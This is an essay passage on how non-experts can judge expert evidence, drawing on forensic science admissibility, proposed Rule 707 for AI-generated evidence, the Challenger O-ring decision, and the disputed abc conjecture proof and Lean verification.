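A judge who decides whether a jury may hear an expert is an outsider too. For much of the twentieth century, American courts asked whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field, and some states still do. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider several factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has;
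- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards controlling how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The judge may weigh these flexibly and doesn't have to require all of them. In 1999 the Court extended the approach to experts who rely on experience instead of science. Fingerprint examiners had no good estimate of their error rate at the time. In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia, Louis Pollak, ruled that examiners could describe similarities between prints but couldn't tell the jury that two prints matched. He reversed himself in March, two years before the Madrid bombing.

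Bite-mark comparison shows how badly general acceptance can fail. Forensic dentists compare marks in a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth, and the field that was supposed to accept the method consisted largely of people who practised it. American courts began admitting their evidence widely in the 1970s. An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992 after a dentist matched his teeth to a bite on the victim, but DNA evidence cleared him in 2002. When researchers later showed photographs of 100 injuries to about forty certified forensic dentists, they agreed unanimously on whether the injury was a human bite in only four cases. Skin stretches and swells, so the environment isn't regular, and the dentists got no more feedback than fingerprint examiners did.

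In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed whether published studies had shown that several forensic methods give accurate and consistent results, a standard it called foundational validity. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* notes that PCAST recommended black-box studies for methods that depend on subjective judgement. Bite-mark analysis failed the standard, and PCAST thought the method had poor prospects of becoming valid. Fingerprint analysis passed, based on the 2011 study and a second study by Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. PCAST wanted jurors to hear that the rate of false identifications could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study, or 1 in 18 based on the second. The second figure included many apparent clerical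 errors.

Forensic practitioners objected strongly to the PCAST report. The FBI said it made unsupported claims and ignored published studies that met its criteria. PCAST asked for those studies, and the Justice Department replied that it had none to add. In a longer response in 2021, the department argued that black-box studies are not the only legitimate way to validate a method, and that no single error rate applies to every laboratory and examiner. The second point is correct, since one examiner made most of the errors in 2022. But this variation is a reason to test individual examiners more often, and it doesn't support a witness who claims to be certain. Forensic examiners may not know their field's error rate themselves. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners from several disciplines, in which 79% could not cite a source for their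 estimate of that rate, and some called a false positive impossible.

Other critics think PCAST was too generous to fingerprints. In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) argue that validity is a property of a defined method, and that fingerprint examiners don't share one, so the black-box studies measure an unknown mixture of techniques. They contrast this with police line-ups, where about a third of real witnesses pick someone known to be innocent, but decades of experiments have shown which procedures reduce mistakes. The lack of a defined method matters a great deal to someone trying to improve a laboratory. A juror mainly needs to know how often examiners like this one are wrong. The studies measure that, provided the examiner in court works much as the volunteers did, but this is hard to check without a defined method.

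Judges have also applied the rules loosely. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably, but many courts left juries to weigh doubts about whether experts had done so. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

### Proposed Rule 707

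Output from an artificial intelligence system can now reach a jury without expert testimony. An employee might run a facial-recognition search and report the result without knowing how the program works, and it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has proposed a new federal Rule 707 that would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

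Commenters disagreed about whether the problem was pressing yet and whether anyone should be allowed to introduce AI evidence without an expert to explain it. Some argued that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability, which is the black-box approach applied to a machine. The committee's new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would let judges rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

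That puts explanation ahead of measurement, which seems backwards given bite-mark analysis, where dentists could explain their conclusions at length but nobody had counted their errors. The committee's caution is still understandable, because a validation test covers only the conditions tested, and the committee worries about parties using a system for purposes its makers never intended. A judge may need an expert to explain whether the test resembles the case.

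In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the courts need the rule and on a companion proposal, Rule 901(c). Until a rule passes, federal judges must decide under the existing rules how much they need to know about a program before a jury hears its answer.

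## The Challenger launch decision: a warning that engineers could not quantify

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA that the next morning would be too cold to launch *Challenger*. NASA's managers wanted to know why. The engineers gave reasons but couldn't say how large the danger was, and by midnight their own managers had overruled them. *Challenger* took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

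The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, traced the disaster to a joint in the right-hand booster, where hot gas had escaped past rubber seals. It also questioned the main participants in the argument the night before the launch, so readers can follow most of what they said.

### What the engineers had seen

Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap that the rings sealed, so they had to spring outwards and fill it within a fraction of a second. Thiokol told NASA in August 1985 that the second ring would seal the joint if the first failed within 170 milliseconds, but would have only a slight chance of doing so if the first failed after 330 milliseconds.

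NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could take the joints apart. After a launch in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol found that hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. The grease behind those rings was "just like coal" along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Florida had been exceptionally cold just before the launch, and Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any other flight.

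Boisjoly suspected that cold rubber was too slow to spring back. His colleague Arnold Thompson squeezed a ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates slightly apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a failed seal in one of these joints could kill the crew.

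Other evidence was more reassuring. In a paper defending the engineers, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report that the rings had held in four full-scale ground firings at 47 to 50°F. Gas also blew past a seal on an October 1985 flight with rings at 75°F, though the grease was light grey and the arcs were only 30 to 40 degrees long, so cold couldn't be the only cause. Thompson's test was also hard to turn into a prediction. If the rings really lost contact for 2.4 seconds, they should have leaked on most warm flights, but they usually didn't, perhaps because the gas pressure pushed them into place.

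### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, the engineers in Utah learned that the temperature would fall to about 22°F overnight and be about 26°F at launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to prepare charts and recommend a minimum temperature. At 8:45 p.m. the engineers began a conference call with NASA staff in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The call had no video, and the engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten.

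Boisjoly explained that cold would make the rings harder and the grease thicker, so the joint would seal more slowly. He later compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew the conditions were "away from goodness". When someone else brought up the leak at 75°F, Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. They asked again for data, and he said he had none beyond the charts. He and Thompson had been trying to get more since October.

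Lund then recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, said the data didn't change the existing case for flying. He also objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, saying it might delay the flight until April. Witnesses disagreed about who had heard the remark about April.

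Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second would seal if the first failed.

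When the call resumed, one of the managers read out the new recommendation. A NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials in charge of the launch never learned of the dispute. One of them, Gene Thomas, testified that they wouldn't have launched below 53°F if they had known.

### Proving the launch unsafe

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission, and he said he hadn't noticed the reversal until days later. Boisjoly described the same pressure.

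The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, showed how unreasonable that standard was. *Challenger*'s two boosters had six joints of this kind, and five of them held. Feynman pointed out that if Boisjoly had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail, he would have been wrong about five of the six. He could only have claimed a higher risk of failure, and no honest estimate of that risk would have proved that the flight would fail.

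When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. If everyone had agreed that there was a 10% chance of losing the shuttle, anyone who needed proof that the launch was safe would still have cancelled it, while anyone who needed proof that it would fail would have gone ahead.

Some participants denied that the burden had shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Brian Russell of Thiokol, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy testified that the questions were no tougher than usual. They may both have been right about the questions, but it also mattered who had to answer them. If the people who want to launch can't prove their case, the shuttle stays on the ground, whereas if the people who want to wait can't prove theirs, it flies.

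### What the undamaged flights added

The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission then added the flights without damage to the comparison.

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

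The middle column alone, with four cold flights and three warm ones, says very little. With the last column added, every cold flight had damage, compared with 15% of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be

C(20,3) / C(24,7) = 1,140 / 346,104,

or about 1 in 304, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line came after the data. Engineers had also increased the pressure of a leak test in early 1984, and damage became much more common afterwards, so the test may account for part of the pattern.

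The engineers had compared just two flights. If temperature made no difference, the colder flight would still have been the worse one half the time, so the comparison favored a temperature effect by a likelihood ratio of at most 2 to 1. They also had Thompson's test and a plausible physical explanation, but the flight records they showed added little to that evidence.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis. (A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses their introduction to warn students against judging a trend from only part of the data.) They used the 23 earlier launches with usable records and modelled the chance p that any one of the six main rings in these joints would suffer damage at temperature t:

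ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

Fitting the model to those launches, with t in degrees Fahrenheit, gives a ≈ 5.1 and b ≈ −0.12. Each one-degree drop in temperature therefore raises the odds of damage by about 12%. At 31°F, the temperature when *Challenger* took off, p is about 0.82, so the model predicts damage to about five of the six rings. At 60°F it predicts damage to fewer than one. But if the model is fitted to only the seven flights with ring damage, b is almost exactly zero, and the model predicts damage to about one ring in five at any temperature.

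Damage would not necessarily cause a disaster, since the second ring might still hold. Allowing for that, the statisticians put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13% is uncertain because no shuttle had flown with rings colder than 53°F, and the model extends the trend another 22 degrees. The statisticians also had the advantage of knowing which part had failed. A 1988 National Academies report had already used the same O-rings to show NASA how to analyse trends and estimate risks, so the methods were not unusual.

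### Tufte's criticism and the engineers' reply

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but failed to show it. None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature, and the charts left out 92% of the temperature data. Their focus on leaks in two flights also invited the objection about the leak at 75°F. Tufte ranked the flights by overall damage and plotted them against temperature. He wrote that "no one would have dared" to launch with such a graph in front of them.

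Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn Tufte's chart. The engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures of the others, along with other data, and had received none of it. Robison and colleagues also say that Tufte mixed air temperatures with calculated ring temperatures, which could differ by 11 degrees, and that he scored general damage when the engineers were worried about gas getting past the seal. This distinction matters because a ring that doesn't seal in time is much more alarming than one that seals and then wears slightly.

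Boisjoly co-wrote the paper and was defending his own conduct, but its point about the missing data is strong. The engineers didn't have the data to make the graph that evening, so they can't be accused of hiding or overlooking it. That doesn't excuse the two organisations, which had a year after the cold flight to collect the temperatures. The paper's objection about air temperature is weaker, because a rough measure can still show a strong pattern.

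Tufte was probably too confident about what the graph would have achieved. It would have answered the objection about the warm flight, but it showed damage, and every damaged joint so far had held well enough for the shuttle to return. The managers' final argument was about how much more damage the rings could take, so they could have accepted the graph and still argued that the second ring would seal.

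McDonald had a simpler argument. He understood that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F, and the forecast was 26°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that interpretation "asinine", since the huge mass of propellant would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold, however cold the seals became. An outsider could have followed this exchange without knowing how O-rings work. But McDonald made the argument in Florida while Thiokol's managers were off the line.

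Most of the warning could therefore have been explained. The argument that cold rubber seals slowly and lets gas escape has few steps, and anyone could compare the forecast with the temperatures of earlier flights. Judging what the soot meant took more experience, though Boisjoly could describe its colour and extent. But he had no reliable way to turn all this into a probability. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, his intuition about that probability deserved only limited trust, because he had seen the results of just one very cold launch.

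### What NASA accepted as evidence

NASA officials told the commission that they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* examines the call using *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a later book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She argued that the people involved had mostly followed their organisations' rules. Those rules favoured measurements and tests that other engineers could check. Boisjoly's photographs and his sense that things were getting worse looked subjective by comparison, and his admission that he couldn't quantify the danger weakened them further.

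Vaughan's account helps explain why experienced engineers could hear the warning and sincerely find it inadequate. It is less convincing as an excuse for the decision, because the same rules should have made them ask for tests showing that the joint worked at 26°F, and they had no such tests. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, but when the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the commission, asked whether those tests had used an actual joint, he said they hadn't.

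NASA also resisted estimating the probability of accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), which quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." The engineers therefore had to quantify a risk for an organisation that distrusted the usual method.

Vaughan also described how NASA and Thiokol gradually came to treat damaged seals as normal. The original designers had expected no damage at all, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Feynman called this "a kind of Russian roulette". The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but a shuttle with a 2% chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 62% chance (0.98²⁴) of doing the same. The record was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely for a perfectly safe shuttle as for one with a 2% risk. NASA's management had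 put the risk at 1 in 100,000, and 24 flights were far too few to confirm that figure.

### Feynman's glass of ice water

At a televised hearing in February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. When he took it out and released the clamp, the rubber didn't spring back for several seconds. Viewers who knew nothing about rockets could see that cold made the rubber slow to recover its shape.

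Feynman's demonstration was persuasive partly because people already knew that the launch had been unusually cold and that investigators had evidence of a leak in a booster joint. He showed how the cold could have contributed. He didn't reproduce the joint, the gas pressure or the second ring, so he couldn't show that the joint would leak at 32°F, let alone how often.

Feynman's ice-water demonstration would probably have changed little the night before the launch. *Evidence is beautiful if it's artfully displayed* (2002), a newspaper column about a lecture by Tufte, notes that Thiokol's engineers already had the information Feynman demonstrated. Thompson's test was more precise, and Thiokol had sent NASA the results five months earlier. Mason testified that the managers had accepted that the first ring might move more slowly. They disagreed with the engineers about whether the joint would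 seal anyway. Both sides expected cold rubber to be stiff, so the demonstration would have given them almost no evidence about who was right.

Testing a complete joint under pressure at the forecast temperature would have directly checked the engineers' warning. They couldn't arrange such a test overnight, and a single success would have been weak evidence that the joint was safe, because a joint with a 10% chance of leaking would pass nine times out of ten.

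### When outsiders demand reasons

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who described cognitive islands, has argued that demanding reasons from experts can make them worse at their work. *Transparency is Surveillance* begins with a warning by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people who must explain themselves in public may invent acceptable reasons and hide their real ones. Nguyen thinks the damage can go further, because experts who can't or won't deceive may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can understand. People need experts to notice things others miss, and Nguyen points out that the demand for reasons keeps them from using that ability.

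Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely on how little they spent on overhead. Donors could easily understand the measure, but it encouraged charities to hire too few staff and underspend on things they needed to work well. A charity manager who knew that another accountant would do more good than another delivery van still had a reason not to hire the accountant.

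Something similar may have happened at Thiokol. Robison and colleagues believe the engineers really thought no shuttle should fly until someone had found and fixed the problem. They had lost that argument in August 1985, when NASA decided to keep flying during a redesign. So they proposed a limit of 53°F, which they could defend as the temperature of the coldest previous flight. This limit was easier for their opponents to attack, because there was nothing special about 53°F and seals had leaked at 75°F. Boisjoly's co-authors reconstructed this reasoning long afterwards, so it is only suggestive evidence for Nguyen's argument.

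The case also fits Nguyen's argument imperfectly because Nguyen is mainly concerned with experts who must satisfy the general public, while Mulloy and Hardy had long experience with rockets and Marshall had its own engineers on the call. A demand for reasons does less harm when the person asking can understand a technical answer. Even so, Mulloy and Hardy didn't get the most useful answer, because nobody had gathered the data.

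Nguyen accepts that experts can be biased, careless or corrupt, and that outsiders sometimes need to check on them. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol told NASA that the leaks after the cold flight were undesirable but acceptable, and on 9 January 1986 it certified the boosters for *Challenger* without mentioning the O-rings. If NASA had deferred to its contractor, it would have accepted those assurances too. Demanding reasons at either point might have led someone to assemble the flight record. Demanding the same evidence a few hours before launch was far less useful, because the engineers had no time to get it.

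### The cost of heeding warnings

NASA could have avoided the disaster by stopping whenever a contractor's engineers were worried, but such warnings weren't rare. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that because of ice on the launch pad, it couldn't assure that the flight was safe. Its engineers had no experience of launching in those conditions and couldn't predict where the ice would go. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice wouldn't hit the orbiter, and NASA went ahead. The commission criticised that decision as well, though it found that the ice hadn't caused the accident.

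The two warnings would have sounded much the same to someone who knew nothing about ice or rubber, because both companies said they were outside their experience and couldn't put a number on the danger. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper that discusses the shuttle, treats this as a problem of setting the best threshold for a warning. People miss real dangers if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, false alarms become expensive and people may learn to ignore them.

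The 1989 estimates give a sense of the stakes. Let L be the cost of losing the shuttle and its crew, and C the cost of waiting. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk from about 13% to 2%, so it was worthwhile if

C < 0.11 × L.

Now suppose only one such warning in fifty is as well founded as Boisjoly's, and the others are groundless. If NASA can't tell which is which, each delay prevents an average of 0.0022 × L in losses. Waiting is still worthwhile if losing a shuttle is more than about 455 times as bad as the delay. That seems likely for a delay of a day or two, but it is much less clear for the two years a redesign would have taken. It is therefore reasonable for an organisation to act on a vague warning if it only has to wait for a warmer day, but it has more reason to insist on numbers before it stops flying.

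NASA's managers could also have asked for a poll of Thiokol's engineers, which would have been simpler to provide than a probability. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching, but nobody polled them after the managers changed the recommendation. Their agreement would have been weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, because they had all worked from the same data, but NASA would still have learned that the new recommendation came from the managers. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at about five the next morning that Thiokol's concern had been resolved. When Rogers asked whether he would have viewed the matter differently if he had known that Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight "almost to a man", Lucas said he was certain he would.

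## The disputed proof of the abc conjecture and proofs checked by computer

Thiokol's engineers had reasons but no quick test that could have settled the argument. In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture that consisted only of such a test. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York, he silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the board, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number and sat down to a standing ovation. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, quotes the story from a 1951 book by the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, who may have added some of the drama, but anyone can repeat the multiplication.

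The 17th-century scholar Marin Mersenne had claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it wasn't, but PrimePages' *193707721* notes that he did so without finding its factors. A doubter therefore had to follow the theory behind his method. Cole told Bell that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Any prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134, which rules out most candidates, but Cole's smaller factor is still the 1,445,580th number of that form. A patient schoolchild could check his answer in an hour by multiplying the factors together.

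### The abc conjecture

Most theorems have no such shortcut. The abc conjecture, which dates from 1985, concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17, the primes are 2, 3 and 17, so d is 102. But for 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, smaller than 9.

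There are infinitely many exceptions of this kind, so the conjecture uses a slightly higher threshold. In the form given by O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, for every ε > 0 there are only finitely many triples with

c > d^(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.2, the threshold for 1 + 8 = 9 is 6^1.2, or about 8.6, so the triple still counts as an exception. With ε = 0.3, the threshold is about 10.3, so the triple no longer counts.

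Nobody can confirm the conjecture by calculation, because there are infinitely many triples to test. A single triple can't refute it either, because it allows a finite number of exceptions. Mathematicians therefore need a proof, which outsiders have to rely on someone else to judge.

### Papers that few could follow

On 30 August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers on his website in which he claimed to prove the conjecture. They used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had spent more than ten years building alone. Asahi Shimbun's *ABC予想証明、異例の長期検証 数学者も「理解不能」* reported that the papers contained so many new terms, symbols and definitions that most readers couldn't grasp even the outline. Joseph Oesterlé, who had helped propose the conjecture, said he couldn't understand the papers, and another mathematician admitted to not even knowing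 which parts they didn't understand.

That autumn, O'Neil argued that an argument isn't a proof until it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the job of whoever claims the proof. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 failed to convince them, according to *easy as abc* (2022). Slashdot's *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reproduces part of a Quanta Magazine report, describes the situation at the end of 2017. Brian Conrad of Stanford wrote that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote that mathematicians were reluctant to say it had a problem, because they couldn't point to a definite error.

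Conrad's remark raises Goldman's question about followers, whose agreement isn't further evidence that the person they follow is right. But IUT took months or years to learn, and the people who could teach it were mostly in Kyoto, so almost anyone who mastered it would have become part of Mochizuki's circle. An outsider couldn't tell whether his supporters agreed with him because they had understood the proof or because they trusted him.

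### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 the German number theorists Scholze and Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they concluded that there was no proof and that small changes wouldn't rescue the strategy. The abc result depends on Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and they located the problem near the end of that corollary's proof.

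Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the same mathematical structure. He measures an object through two different copies, treats the results as measurements of the same thing, and obtains an inequality from which abc would follow. The comparison works only if both measurements use the same scale. As a rough analogy, a room at 30 degrees Celsius is hotter than one at 80 degrees Fahrenheit, even though 30 is the smaller number. Scholze and Stix argued that once the scales are consistent, the inequality no longer contains any useful information.

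Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. He said that the copies must keep separate labels, and that by merging copies he had deliberately kept apart, they had refuted an argument he never made.

James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to sympathise with the critics. He explained why in a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a blog post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit. In his analogy, an equation produces an error message when a program runs on one computer. Putting its two sides on separate computers removes the message, but the equation is still wrong. Boyd thinks the labels work like the separate computers, and that Scholze and Stix in effect ran everything on one machine.

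Any trained reader is supposed to be able to check a proof step by step, however long it is, and by 2018 mathematicians knew which step of Mochizuki's proof was in dispute. But deciding whether he could validly treat the two measurements as the same required long familiarity with his theory, so for most mathematicians this step was as hard to judge as a thick problem.

### What Mochizuki's record was worth

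Mochizuki had an excellent record. He completed his doctorate at Princeton in his early twenties under Gerd Faltings, who had won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. In the 1990s he proved an important conjecture by Alexander Grothendieck in anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT later grew. Mathematicians ignore most people who claim to have proved a famous conjecture, but they held conferences about Mochizuki's papers, and two leading experts flew to Japan to discuss them. His record probably also made readers slower to call the proof wrong, since readers who got lost could reasonably suspect that the fault was their own.

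It couldn't show that the proof was right, because very good mathematicians sometimes announce proofs that don't work. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. An anonymous commenter on Woit's post, who writes as a working mathematician, said they had pointed out perhaps eight to ten such errors in the past decade. By the commenter's account, the authors typically insisted for a couple of days that the critic had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap and spent a few months trying to fix it.

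That pattern is more useful to an outsider than the author's earlier successes. Wiles accepted that his first proof had a gap, and other experts then accepted the repair. Mochizuki and his critics have never agreed on whether his proof has a gap, and experts outside his circle have not reached a consensus that it is complete.

### Publication without agreement

In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that a journal had accepted the papers, which appeared in print in 2021. The journal belongs to Mochizuki's institute and he is its chief editor, but colleagues handled the papers without him. Woit's *Latest on abc*, a blog post from that month, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts stood behind a public statement that it was flawed. Scholze told the journal Nature, "My judgment has not changed in any way." Asahi Shimbun wrote that the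 checking had finished and the proof was now established.

Acceptance by a respected journal is normally the best sign a layperson can get that a theorem is true. It is evidence because referees are supposed to judge a paper independently of its author and give reasons that would satisfy other experts. Here the referees were anonymous and the best-known critics remained unconvinced, so outsiders could learn little from the announcement.

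A layperson now faces a third specialist, Joshi, who disagrees with both Mochizuki and Scholze. Joshi (2024) claims to complete Mochizuki's proof with a theory of his own. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never properly established that the many structures his proof compares are different from one another. He also argues that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that such structures can't exist. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's work, and the other experts Woit has asked are pessimistic about it.

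### How a proof assistant works

No mathematician can check every result they use. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how they rely instead on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Another option is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013.

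The user first writes the statement to be proved in Lean's language, then a proof. A mathematician writing on paper might say that the sum of two even numbers is obviously even, but in Lean someone has to show that if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). A large part of the program fills in routine steps and expands the user's shortcuts. A much smaller part, called the kernel, then checks every elementary step against a fixed list of logical rules. A mistake in the large part doesn't let a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever the large part produces. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell that the accounts balance without knowing the business.

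So a reader no longer has to trust the author's care or reputation, but does have to trust the kernel and the statement. Xataka lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed in November 2026 for any proof advertised as checked in Lean:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

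A computer can answer the second and third, and people can reduce the risk of a bug by running the proof through checkers that different programmers wrote. The first needs a person who knows the mathematics. For example, another way to state the abc conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a single number K such that c < K × d^(1 + ε) for all triples. If someone mistakenly let each triple have its own K, the statement would be trivial, because K = c always works. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the file might still have "abc conjecture" at the top. But checking one statement for a slip like this is much easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

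### Kepler's conjecture and Scholze's doubts about his own theorem

Human referees have the most trouble with long proofs. If every page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden fatal error, a ten-page proof would be 99% likely to be sound, but a 500-page proof only 61%.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof combined a few hundred pages of text with very large computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. They had checked much of the written argument but couldn't certify all the calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the whole proof.

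Hales decided to have a computer check the whole proof, including the calculations. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003, and his team finished it in August 2014 using two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. Removing the referees' last 1% of doubt took more than eleven years, which explains why few mathematicians at the time wanted to check their own theorems this way.

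Scholze did want a computer check of one of his own proofs. By 2020 he had won a Fields Medal, and he and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem on which they planned to build a new approach to analysis. He still had some doubt about the proof and suspected that nobody else had worked through the details. That December he challenged Lean users to verify it. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin had confirmed the part that worried him most by the middle of 2021, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The project was called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, after the "liquid" objects in the theorem.

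Few living mathematicians have a better record than Scholze, and most of his colleagues would have accepted the theorem on his word. But he named the step he was unsure of and asked strangers to test it. During that work, Commelin also found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's more complicated ingredients.

### Trying to formalise Mochizuki's argument

If someone produced a proof of abc that Lean's kernel accepted, it could very quickly settle whether abc is true. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who commented on Woit's post, expects that any remaining quarrel about labels would then matter little. He also points out that a failure to formalise Mochizuki's argument wouldn't show that it is wrong, because Mochizuki could blame the people who tried, or Lean itself. A formal disproof of abc would refute him, but Chow doubts that anyone believes one exists.

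Two groups are now trying. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, outlines a project with Hoshi and others that begins with the disputed step, for which they have written skeletal Lean code. He presents formalisation largely as a way of communicating the theory to others. The second group, Project LANA, is based at ZEN University, an online university in Japan. It began preparing in 2023 and published an interim report in July 2026. According to ZEN University's summary, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result just before it. In particular, the project found that the papers don't clearly explain why two calculations of the same kind of volume are equivalent, as Mochizuki says they are.

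LANA has suspended judgement. Its members accept that there may be a gap, but also think they may not yet understand the theory deeply enough. In *Various and Sundry*, a post from the same month, Woit says more bluntly that LANA had found a precise gap at the point where Scholze and Stix placed it in 2018.

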